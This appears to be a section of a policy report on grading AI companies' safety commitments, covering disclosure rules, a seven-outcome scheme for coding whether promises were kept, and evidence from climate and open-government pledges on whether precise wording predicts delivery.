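California's SB 53 requires large developers that materially modify their frameworks to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. According to Zhu, signatories to the EU Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update describing how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days.

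Neither requires a company to list every commitment it changed. A company can sincerely explain why it revised its framework and still leave out half of the changes. The SB 53 duty hasn't visibly helped so far. The strict silent rate was 60 percent in the three revisions published before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67 percent in the five published since. Different companies revised in each period, so the comparison can't show that the law made things worse.

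It isn't always clear which document the duty to justify changes covers. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a framework to meet legal requirements, separate from their better-known policy. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If the duty applies only to the legal document, a company could weaken the more ambitious policy without having to explain the change.

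Companies may also weaken some voluntary promises to match the law. When Microsoft halved the frequency of its framework reviews, it said it was aligning with regulatory obligations, and its new minimum of one review every twelve months matches the EU Code.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline would be enough to comply, but a company could bury an important change among dozens of trivial edits, so such a list would be more useful. The AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it could calculate a silent revision rate for each of them now, without a new law.

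## Recording whether commitments were kept

Graders can score a commitment's wording and verifiability as soon as a company publishes it, but judging whether the company kept it takes longer. By the time the commitment falls due, the company may have rewritten it, deleted it or stopped mentioning it, so "kept" and "broken" don't cover every case. The scheme below has seven outcomes. Like the wording checklist, it is an illustration, not a published standard.

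| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did what it promised by the due date | Google DeepMind had a safety framework in place before the summit in France |
| Kept late | The company did it after the due date | Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its deadline in 2024 |
| Broken | The commitment fell due and the company did not do it | Mistral has published no safety framework |
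| Withdrawn before it fell due | The company removed or loosened the commitment and told readers | Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause training |
| Dropped without notice | The company removed, loosened or stopped mentioning the commitment without telling readers | OpenAI's promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models |
| Not yet due | The commitment is in force, but its date or trigger has not arrived | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
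| Cannot be told | The commitment has fallen due, or may have, and outsiders lack the evidence | Most companies' protection of their model weights |

"Kept" describes what the company did. In the comparison of framework versions, it meant only that the wording had survived.

### Choosing an outcome

The grader first checks whether the commitment fell due while it was still in force. If it did, the grader ignores later edits, so that a company can't turn a broken promise into a withdrawn one by deleting it a week after the deadline. If the company changed the text before the deadline, the outcome depends on whether it told readers. A partial announcement counts as no notice, as in Zhu's strict rate.

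When a company replaces a commitment with a looser one, the grader records an outcome for the old version and opens a new entry for the replacement. Axios reported that reviewers for the AI Safety Index thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. The four would not necessarily get the same outcome, and one company can get different outcomes for different revisions. Anthropic gave no notice when it first weakened its promise to pause in October 2024. When it replaced the promise in February 2026, it explained why at length, so it withdrew that version openly.

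A commitment to an ongoing practice, such as testing every model before release, applies anew at each release. The grader should therefore code each release separately and report, for example, that the company kept the promise five times out of six. If a company kept only part of a commitment, that commitment usually contains more than one action, and the splitting rule already separates them.

Some commitments apply only once a model crosses a threshold. If only the company knows whether that has happened, "not yet due" should be recorded as the company's own claim.

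Each entry also needs a date and a note of whether the evidence came from the company, an independent party or the press. Companies rarely publish proof of their own failures, so a grader who reads only company documents will find few broken commitments.

### Climate targets that disappeared

The best evidence that dropped promises need their own category comes from climate targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined what became of the emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020, using the companies' reports to CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. It counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions.

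By their own reports, 633 of the companies (61 percent) met their target and 88 (8 percent) missed it. The other 320 (31 percent) had not met their 2020 target when they last reported on it, and they stopped reporting on it before the final results were due. Jiang and colleagues excluded any company that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, so these 320 were still reporting to CDP.

Some of the 320 had promised to cut their total emissions rather than emissions per unit of output. Jiang and colleagues used these companies' disclosed emissions to calculate that 63.2 percent of them would have missed their targets. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how a grader treats the disappeared targets.

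| Treatment of the 320 companies | Share that met their target |
|---|---|
| Leave them out as missing data | 88% (633 of 721) |
| Assume that 63.2 percent missed | 72% (751 of 1,041) |
| Count them all as missed | 61% (633 of 1,041) |

The middle row is an estimate because it applies the 63.2 percent to companies whose results nobody could calculate. If it is roughly right, about 290 companies missed their targets, more than three times the 88 that reported missing them.

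Leaving out the disappeared targets makes companies' records look too good, but counting them all as failures is unfair to some. Jiang and colleagues think some companies probably deleted a target once they expected to miss it, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. As a group, companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets, although they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic doesn't explain many of the disappearances, because only 15 percent of them happened in 2020.

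The 31 percent may also be too low, because Jiang and colleagues gave each company a single outcome. A company that met one target and silently dropped another counted as having met its target. Graders of AI companies can avoid this by recording an outcome for every commitment.

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the miss. The media covered three of the 88 failures (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), and all three companies had admitted the miss themselves. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that disappeared. Twelve companies issued press releases about their results, and all 12 had met their targets.

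Companies also faced almost no consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change afterwards in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or environmental shareholder proposals. One exception was that MSCI, a ratings agency, gave lower ratings to companies that had missed easy targets. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when companies first announced their targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target even if it later missed it.

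FedEx and Kraft Heinz did seem to suffer. In the days around the news stories, their shares fell about 4 and 6 percent relative to what the researchers expected, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest, as Jiang and colleagues note, that companies may suffer for a failure only if they admit it. A tally of broken AI promises could be biased in the same way against companies that disclose their failures. Outsiders know that Anthropic's evaluations were three days late only because Anthropic disclosed it. Graders should record who revealed each failure and be wary of ranking companies by the number of failures alone.

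A larger share of targets disappeared in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing than elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may face more pressure to succeed, which would make missing a target worse for them than letting it disappear. California's SB 53 could create a similar incentive, since the state can fine a company for breaking a promise in its framework, but a company that removes the promise first only has to publish a justification.

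### The White House commitments

The most complete record of whether AI companies kept their commitments is Wang and colleagues' study, which answered its 30 yes-or-no questions about the White House commitments for all 16 signatories. The researchers collected each company's main documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for anything else the company had done under each question since the beginning of 2023, and checked the links it returned. They counted only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. When a question concerned a particular model, they judged the company on its flagship model.

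The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
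| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Wang and colleagues report an average score for model weights of 17 percent in their abstract but 22.9 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the charts, although the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero. The average is 22.9 percent with Palantir's three points and 16.7 percent without them. The text also gives a top score of 66.7 percent. Five companies with at most that score could not bring the average above 20.8 percent, so the 17 percent figure fits the text. The discrepancy barely affects the overall average, which falls from 53.3 to 52.7 percent without Palantir's three points.

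Companies scored best on commitments they had other reasons to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell those models. All 16 got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

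Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, 69 percent to 45 percent. Wang and colleagues think the commitments probably suited the July signatories' existing business better. If so, some of the high scores may reflect what companies would have done anyway, and the study has no earlier scores to compare them with.

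A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, so most zeros belong under "cannot be told". The zeros for public reporting are different, because a company that promised to publish something and didn't has broken its promise.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. Eight companies that make no images or audio got full marks for watermarking. Those marks account for 32 of the 256 points the study awarded, and without those questions the average falls from 53 to 50 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some exploitation.

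Others judged the same commitments more strictly. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher behind AI Lab Watch, who thought companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks. He argued that the relevant commitment was worded so loosely that even these programmes arguably complied. Wang and colleagues gave all three companies at least half marks for it.

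The two assessments agree more closely on red-teaming. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every listed danger.

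Companies could make this work much easier by publishing what they have done about each commitment, as Anthropic does on a web page that Wang and colleagues praise. The researchers don't treat that page as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments, and they reject some of other companies' claims. Meta, for instance, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing beyond what a company makes public.

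### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The Seoul framework promise is much easier to code because it had a deadline, the French summit of 10 February 2025, and anyone could see whether a company had published a document. The only complication is that lists differ on which companies failed to keep it.

METR lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It lists IBM and Samsung separately because they had published something related. The other twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks. Of the sixteen companies that signed at the Seoul summit, six also lacked a framework. That six includes IBM and Samsung but not 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined only three days before the deadline.

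The table treats IBM's and Samsung's documents as insufficient, following the rule that a document's content decides whether it is a framework.

| Outcome | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Kept late | xAI | None |
| Broken | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

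The entry for xAI is debatable because its document was marked as a draft, and a draft doesn't commit a company to much. By December 2025 METR no longer listed it as a draft. OpenAI's framework was also still labeled "Beta" at the deadline, but OpenAI was already using it to rate its models.

METR's total was still twelve in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and Mistral still had no framework in July 2026. A signatory that no longer built advanced models could have said before the deadline that the promise had stopped making sense for it, and the grader would then have coded the promise as withdrawn. In the text that AGORA archives, the signatories also promised to publicly explain any changes to their approaches and the reasons for them, so a signatory that silently abandons its framework breaks that promise too.

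The Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaching its framework, judged the sixteen original signatories more harshly. It announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker nine days after the deadline (The Midas Project, 2025). Ten companies had left at least one component of the commitment unfulfilled, six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The six companies without a framework must be among the ten, so the other four had published frameworks that the graders found incomplete. Meta and xAI were two of those four.

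Both counts are reasonable, but they measure different things. The table above records only whether each company published a framework on time. The Midas Project also checked whether the framework contained what the signatories had promised, such as clear thresholds for intolerable risk. Those are separate commitments under the splitting rule, and a company like Meta can keep the first while breaking others. Combining them in one letter grade hides which commitments a company broke.

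### Grok 4's missing model card

xAI provides a useful test of "kept late". In July 2025 it released Grok 4, then its most advanced model, without a model card. It published one in August, about six weeks later. xAI never signed the White House commitments, but the Seoul text repeats their promise to report publicly on what models can do and where they fall short.

The Seoul signatories set no deadline for these reports, but the day of release is a sensible default because people need the information when they start using a model. By that standard, xAI's report was late. xAI could argue that it kept the promise because there was no deadline, but that reading seems too generous, since it would allow a report to arrive after the model's retirement. Each entry needs a date because a grader who looked on 1 August would have had to code the promise as broken, while one who looked on 1 September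 would have found a model card and might not have noticed the delay.

### OpenAI's compute promise

OpenAI's promise of computing power is the hardest of the five examples to code. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the company never delivered the promised amount, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work. They said the team received far less than 20 percent in OpenAI's quarterly budgets and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had just resigned and written publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

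The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 article in *The New Yorker* in which four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual share of the company's compute at between 1 and 2 percent. A researcher added that most of the team's compute was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money.

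These accounts are consistent, and several come from people in a position to know, but nearly all are anonymous, and they concern one team. OpenAI's reply depends on the difference between that team and the whole company. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reports that five US senators questioned the company about its safety practices in the summer of 2024, and that it answered that it would continue to uphold the promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then described the promise as 20 percent for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reproduced.

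The original wording supports part of this reply. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so a shortfall in one team's budget doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI also wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on making current products such as ChatGPT safer. Altman's version would apparently let OpenAI count that work too, which makes the promise much easier to keep.

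The timing is also unclear. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years, so the period ends in July 2027. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether this meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until a large final instalment. The 1 to 2 percent seems to fall short of even 5 percent a year, though the percentages may refer to different totals. OpenAI has also grown since 2023. If its compute has increased tenfold, the whole promise would equal only 2 percent of its current total, and OpenAI could still deliver it before the deadline.

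"Broken" is therefore too strong a code before July 2027, but "not yet due" is too lenient, because OpenAI disbanded the team it had called its chief research bet on superintelligence alignment and then described a looser promise as if it had been the original one. The best code is "dropped without notice", with a note that the evidence comes from the press and from OpenAI's own statements. If OpenAI later publishes figures showing that it spent the promised compute on superintelligence alignment, the grader should change the entry to "kept".

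### Outcomes of the five examples

| Commitment | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Framework promise (Seoul) | Kept by 11 of 20 signatories, kept late by one, broken by eight | Public documents |
| Trust and safety clause (White House) | Kept by two of the first seven signatories; cannot be told for five | Company documents |
| Compute promise (OpenAI) | Dropped without notice | Press reports and OpenAI's statements |
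| 2x threshold (Google DeepMind) | Dropped without notice | Two versions of the framework |
| 14-day wait (Anthropic) | Not yet due | The date of the promise |

Wang and colleagues gave a company the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team if it publicly identified the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection qualified, for including safety assessments in their launch preparations and letting their teams block malicious users. Another grader could easily define "empowering" differently and get a different list. The entry also covers only one of the five promises in that sentence of the commitments.

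Google DeepMind removed the number from its 2x threshold without announcing the change, so the original version counts as dropped without notice. Outsiders can't tell whether any of its models would have met the old threshold before the change. If one had, the promises attached to that threshold would already have been due, and the outcome might be worse than "dropped without notice".

Anthropic announced its 14-day wait on 30 November 2026, so even a model that finished training that day would still be within the wait. Once the first waiting period ends, the outcome will probably be "cannot be told", unless Anthropic publishes its records or the evaluators it has agreed to host report when researchers first used the model.

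## Evidence from climate and other pledges that wording predicts delivery

Few AI commitments have come due, and outsiders often can't tell whether those were kept. Corporate climate pledges and open-government commitments have a longer record, and researchers have coded the wording of thousands of them. If organisations break vague promises more often than precise ones, the pattern should appear in that record.

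### Vague reports and rising emissions

Bingler and colleagues tested this on about 1,500 large companies by comparing each company's Cheap Talk Index, the share of its climate commitments that are vague, with the growth of its greenhouse gas emissions. Their models allow for differences between countries and between sectors in each year. The index runs from 0 to 1, so each estimate below is the gap in emissions growth between a company whose commitments were all vague and one whose commitments were all specific. The figures come from the slides for their working paper, which give two estimates for each measure in the later period. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

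| Period | Emissions counted | Estimated gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | Scopes 1 and 2 | −0.10 | 0.38 |
| 2010 to 2020 | All three scopes | −0.02 | 0.86 |
| 2017 to 2020 | Scopes 1 and 2 | 0.07 and 0.13 | 0.28 and 0.01 |
| 2017 to 2020 | All three scopes | 0.32 and 0.32 | Below 0.001 |

Over the whole decade, companies with vague commitments did no worse than the others. From 2017 to 2020, however, their total emissions grew faster, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The slides probably express growth as a proportion, in which case a company whose index was 0.1 higher than a similar company's increased its total emissions about 3 percentage points faster. In the abstract of the version published in 2024, Bingler and colleagues link cheap talk to higher emissions growth without limiting the claim to the later years.

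The models compare wording and emissions in the same year, so they don't show that vague wording gives advance warning of rising emissions. A company's annual report for 2018 comes out in early 2019, when the company already has a good idea how its year went. If its emissions rose, it may write vaguely because it has nothing better to report. The index also counts past actions, so a company that has cut its emissions can lower its score by describing the cuts. Some of the association may therefore come from the way the index works.

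The result also depends on which emissions the researchers count. It is strongest for total emissions, which for most large companies come mainly from suppliers and customers, the sources that companies control least and often have to estimate. For scopes 1 and 2, where a company's own plans matter most, both estimates are less than half as large, and one of them could easily be due to chance. Even the best model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in emissions growth, so a company's index would hardly help predict that growth.

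In the study's one test where the wording comes first, companies with a higher index in one year tended to have more environmental controversies in the news the next year. The evidence for this link is weak over the whole decade (p = 0.08) and stronger for 2017 to 2020 (p = 0.01). Companies also tended to use vaguer wording in years when they had bad publicity, perhaps because they were trying to repair their reputations. A controversy isn't the same as a broken promise, but the next-year result is the closest the study comes to showing that vague wording precedes trouble.

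### Which companies write specifically

Investor pressure seems to make companies write more precisely. Companies that Climate Action 100+ engages with have a lower index, and this also holds when Bingler and colleagues use the previous year's engagement.

Companies whose targets the Science Based Targets initiative had validated did not write significantly less vaguely than other companies (p = 0.41). Bingler and colleagues mention a slight improvement after a year in their summary for investors, but the slides put it at 0.3 percentage points (p = 0.79), which is not a detectable improvement. A validated target is about as precise as a climate commitment gets, but a company can state it in a paragraph or two, and the index also counts all the vaguer paragraphs around it. A company whose overall wording is rated vague can therefore still have made one very precise promise.

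*Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) applied the same specificity labels to reports from 828 companies listed in the United States. It counted a report as specific if more than 40 percent of its climate paragraphs were labelled specific. The share of specific reports rose from 66 percent among companies with the lowest direct emissions to 100 percent among those with the highest, contrary to the paper's expectation that heavy emitters would write more vaguely than light ones. The share also rose with market value, from 69 percent of the smallest companies to 95 percent of the largest.

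The result on investor engagement is harder to interpret because Climate Action 100+ chooses the largest emitters, which may write more precisely anyway. Bingler and colleagues control for sector and company finances, but a sector's biggest emitters could still differ from the rest in other ways.

Hassani and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the link between vague wording and emissions growth, since a heavy emitter can be cutting its emissions while a light one increases them. But they looked at only one report per company, so they can't show whether the companies that wrote specifically later did what they said. Their results show that a company's wording depends on its size and the scrutiny it attracts, as well as its intentions.

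### Climate talk and later emissions

Other researchers have followed companies forward in time, but they measured how much executives talked about the climate, not how precisely.

In the working paper *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (2022, revised March 2026), Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues studied the earnings calls of 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024, in which executives present results and answer analysts' questions. Talking about climate more than a company's ordinary characteristics would explain predicted later cuts in its carbon dioxide emissions. Unscripted answers were the best predictor. The cuts took longer to appear in industries where reducing emissions is technically difficult, such as energy.

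Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026), in *Measuring climate credibility?*, reached a different conclusion using earnings calls and emissions data for 2,707 companies between 2010 and 2021. They counted climate-related word pairs and compared each company with itself over time. More climate talk in executives' prepared remarks did not predict higher or lower emissions one, two or three years later (p = 0.38, 0.66 and 0.98), and executives' answers to questions did not predict the next year's change in emissions.

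The studies differ in how they measure talk and in which companies they compare, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. Until someone reconciles them, how much a company says about the climate is a poor guide to what it will do. Chortareas and colleagues did find that more climate talk in prepared remarks was followed by slightly more news reports of greenwashing the next year. This resembles Bingler and colleagues' result on controversies, though the reason may be that companies with more at stake on climate attract more coverage.

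A separate result from Chortareas and colleagues gives reason for caution about the Cheap Talk study by Bingler and colleagues. Chortareas and colleagues first found that companies whose emissions had grown a lot relative to their earlier climate talk relied less on bank loans. When they compared each company with its own past instead of with other companies in its industry, the association shrank by about four-fifths and was no longer distinguishable from chance. The Cheap Talk emissions models compare companies only with one another, so lasting traits, such as fast growth combined with a weak sustainability department, could produce both vague reports and rising emissions.

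The emissions data are another weakness. In the database that Chortareas and colleagues used, a company's total emissions were exactly the same as the year before in 3,929 cases. Real emissions almost never repeat exactly, so the provider probably carried many of the old figures forward. Errors like these make it harder to detect any effect of wording.

### Precise targets that companies miss

Studies of numerical targets are a narrower test of whether wording predicts delivery. Every target with a percentage and a year is already fairly specific, so differences in delivery among these targets must have other causes.

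Ioannou, Li and Serafeim reported in 2016 that companies with more difficult carbon targets completed a larger share of them. In 2019, Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer found that emissions fell at companies whose targets promised deeper cuts, covered a longer period or applied to total emissions instead of emissions per unit of output, although having a target made no difference overall. They interpreted these features as signs that a company was serious about its target. Both results suggest that ambitious targets are not especially likely to fail, consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that ambition did not explain why companies missed their 2020 targets.

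Jiang and colleagues followed only precise targets, yet 39 percent of the companies either missed theirs or stopped reporting on it. Precise wording doesn't guarantee delivery, but it did let the researchers discover the failures. They could not have calculated whether a company had missed a promise to "reduce our footprint over time".

The current figures are no more encouraging. *Emission Impossible*, Jones's 2026 report for the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 84 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025. The table shows how many companies with a target for each type of emissions had failed to reduce those emissions since 2021.

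| Target covers | Companies whose emissions were flat or higher |
|---|---|
| Scope 1 (own operations) | 58% |
| Scope 2 (purchased energy) | 40% |
| Scope 3 (suppliers and customers) | 62% |

Jones cautions that flat or rising emissions don't prove that a company will miss its target. Many targets are not due until 2030 or later, and some companies may be planning large cuts close to the deadline. But only 24 percent of the sustainability executives polled by the Conference Board were confident about most of their goals. When asked what might lead their company to delay or change a target, 55 percent cited cost or competition for capital.

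Companies have done best on scope 2 emissions, where they can buy renewable electricity. Median scope 2 emissions fell by about 59 percent when companies counted their energy contracts, but by only about 39 percent when measured using the local grid. Delivery may depend at least as much on how easy a promise is to carry out and how the company is allowed to measure progress as on the wording.

### Promises by governments

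The closest parallel to AI commitments is probably the Open Government Partnership, in which member governments volunteer reforms such as publishing contracts or protecting whistleblowers, usually in two-year action plans. Reviewers assess whether each commitment is specific enough to verify, how much would change if the government carried it out, and how much of it the government has completed. These ratings resemble the scores for specificity, ambition and delivery that a grader would give an AI company.

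The Open Government Partnership's *Ambitions and Realities in OGP Commitments* analysed the ratings for 33 countries, counting a commitment as completed if the government had made at least substantial progress on it. Governments were more likely to complete specific commitments than vague ones. They were less likely to complete ambitious commitments than modest ones, and new commitments than those that continued existing policy. More democratic and less corrupt countries also completed more. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

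This is the most direct evidence that specific promises are more likely to be kept, but some of the link may come from how reviewers assess them. Falla (2017), in *Why OGP Commitments Fall Behind*, examined commitments that governments had withdrawn or not started. He classed the text as vague if it listed no concrete deliverables or milestones that would let a reviewer identify progress. A government could do something useful under such a commitment and the reviewer would still have nothing to check it against, so vague commitments will tend to look less complete than they are.

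Falla also found that lack of money or technical skill held up about one in three of the unfulfilled commitments, more than vague wording or any other type of problem. Problems with the text became much less common in later action plans, after the partnership had trained officials to write measurable commitments.

*When More Is More* (Vossler and Foti, 2018) examined what 792 Open Government Partnership commitments achieved. The partnership gave a star to commitments that were specific, relevant to open government, potentially transformative and at least substantially complete. Of the 792, 57 had a star and 20 had produced outstanding changes in how open the government was. Fifteen were in both groups, compared with the one or two expected by chance (57 × 20 / 792 = 1.4).

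That is weaker evidence for good drafting than it looks, because the star partly depends on completion, and a government is unlikely to get outstanding results from a reform it never carried out. A fairer test leaves completion out of the definition. Governments at least substantially completed 63 percent of the 87 commitments that met all the other conditions for a star, about the same share as for all commitments. Good design on paper didn't raise completion, possibly because the ambition that a star requires offset the advantage of specificity. Vossler and Foti also acknowledge that some commitments with vague wording or an unclear link to open government missed out on a star despite achieving significant reforms.

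*OGP Vital Signs* (Falla Lopez, 2021) reviewed nearly 200 of the partnership's national action plans from 2012 to 2020. The share of commitments specific enough to verify rose to 96 percent, but the share that governments completed stayed at about two-thirds. If precise wording caused delivery, completion should have improved.

This test has limited power because most commitments were probably verifiable to begin with. If the verifiable share rose from 80 to 96 percent, and governments completed verifiable commitments 20 percentage points more often than the others, average completion would rise by only about 3 points (0.16 × 20). Ordinary year-to-year variation could hide a change that small.

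Other factors were more clearly linked to completion. Completion rates in the richest member countries were more than 30 percent higher than in the poorest, even after Falla Lopez controlled for other differences. Completion was also higher where officials and civil society groups met regularly to discuss the plan. These are associations too, but they suggest that resources and outside attention matter a good deal.

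### Experiments with specific goals

None of these studies randomly assigned specific or vague promises, so none can cleanly separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the kind of organisation that chose it. Psychologists have randomly assigned goals to individuals. In a typical experiment, they give some people a specific, difficult goal, such as solving a certain number of problems in an hour, and tell others to do their best.

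In a 2002 review, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the theory behind these experiments, reported that people with specific, difficult goals consistently did better. The average advantage was between 0.42 and 0.80 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect. They also explained that specificity doesn't raise performance by itself, because a specific goal can be easy, but it does reduce the variation in people's performance, since everyone knows what they are aiming for.

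These results give limited support to the idea that a precise promise can change behaviour. The people in the experiments had accepted their goals and could usually reach them through their own effort, whereas a company's public promise may never become a goal for the staff who would have to carry it out. An executive can announce an exact figure without giving anyone the budget to reach it, and a company can make a vague public statement while setting strict internal targets. The experiments also suggest that exact promises requiring almost no effort, such as the launch-day type, would do least to improve performance.

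### Whether specific wording causes delivery

Specific promises could be kept more often even if wording had no effect. Suppose that 100 companies each make one promise, and that half of them mean to keep it. The companies that mean it word their promises specifically 80 percent of the time and deliver 90 percent of the time. The others word theirs specifically 30 percent of the time and deliver 20 percent of the time. Within each group, wording doesn't affect delivery.

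| | Specific promises | Vague promises |
|---|---|---|
| From companies that mean it | 40 | 10 |
| From companies that don't | 15 | 35 |
| Delivered | 39 of 55 (71%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The last row shows that specific promises are twice as likely to be kept. In this example, better wording would not improve delivery, although a reader who saw only that row might think it would. If a law made all 100 companies write specific promises, they would still keep 55 in total, as they do now. Vague wording would also stop being a warning sign, because nobody would use it.

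The evidence seems to fit this kind of selection better than a strong effect of wording. Governments tend to complete work they had already begun, and such work is easier to describe precisely. Companies' wording varies with their size, their emissions and the pressure from investors and the press. Part of the remaining association probably comes from measurement, since reviewers can't easily credit a vague promise as kept. Wording may still have some effect, because a named deadline helps staff plan and gives outsiders grounds to complain if it is missed. The goal-setting experiments make that plausible, but no study of public pledges described here isolates it.

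Vague wording can serve as an early warning even if the reason for failure is unknown, provided that vague promises tend to fail more often. The evidence that they do is moderate for government reforms and weak for climate pledges. A low wording score is a reason to look more closely at a promise, but it should count for less than direct evidence such as a budget, a published plan or a record of keeping similar promises. The score will become less useful as a warning if companies learn to write precisely just to score well.

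New reporting rules could help separate cause from selection, because they push all companies to write more precisely, whatever their intentions. *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity* (Bax, Paterlini and Valentini, 2026) examines how an EU directive affected the climate reporting of 50 of the largest companies in the euro area, using reports from 2020 to 2024. Researchers could follow the same companies' emissions over the next few years. If companies that the rules forced to be precise cut their emissions faster than similar companies outside the rules, that would be much better evidence that wording itself matters.

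## Testing the prediction on AI commitments

No published study appears to have tested whether AI companies break vague safety promises more often than precise ones. Researchers have graded the wording of some promises and companies' compliance with others. Stelling and colleagues scored the wording of twelve frameworks without checking what the companies then did. Wang and colleagues scored what companies had done about the White House commitments without grading the wording, and The Midas Project did much the same for the Seoul commitments.

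Two other studies come close to testing the prediction. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) compared what four developers wrote about responsible AI on their websites with their technical documents and their chatbots' answers. It concluded that the companies had not made responsible AI a priority, but technical documents are also text, so the comparison can't show whether anyone kept a promise. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compared words with actions in Chinese companies. After it controlled for lasting differences between companies, a score for their talk about AI had almost no power to predict their actual investment in it. Its method is a useful precedent, though it studied investment in AI rather than safety promises.

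Eight companies appear in both Stelling and colleagues' study and Wang and colleagues' study. The two rankings of these companies have a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. This correlation is very weak evidence that good wording leads to delivery. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence of companies' actions at the end of 2024, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded for these companies date from 2025. The two studies also covered different promises, and publishing a lot raises a company's score in both.

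### Designing a fair test

Researchers should score each commitment's wording before the commitment falls due, because a scorer who already knows that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team may read the company's compute promise to that team less generously. They should also fix the cut-off between "specific" and "vague" in advance, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the more interesting result. Publishing a hash of the score sheet on the day of scoring would let others confirm that nobody changed it later.

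At the same time, the scorers should write down what would count as breaking each promise. Different people should then use those notes to code the outcomes, without seeing the wording scores. They will still notice which promises are vague when they read them, but the notes leave them less room to be lenient or harsh.

Twelve of the sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored got the point for advancing AI safety research, a promise that almost any research project satisfies. Only two got the point for red-teaming that covered every danger on a specific list. Part of this gap comes from the marking, because Wang and colleagues had decided to credit any constructive step towards the vaguest commitments. The results therefore don't show that companies keep vague promises six times as often as precise ones. Marking can also bias results the other way, as it probably did in the Open Government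 Partnership.

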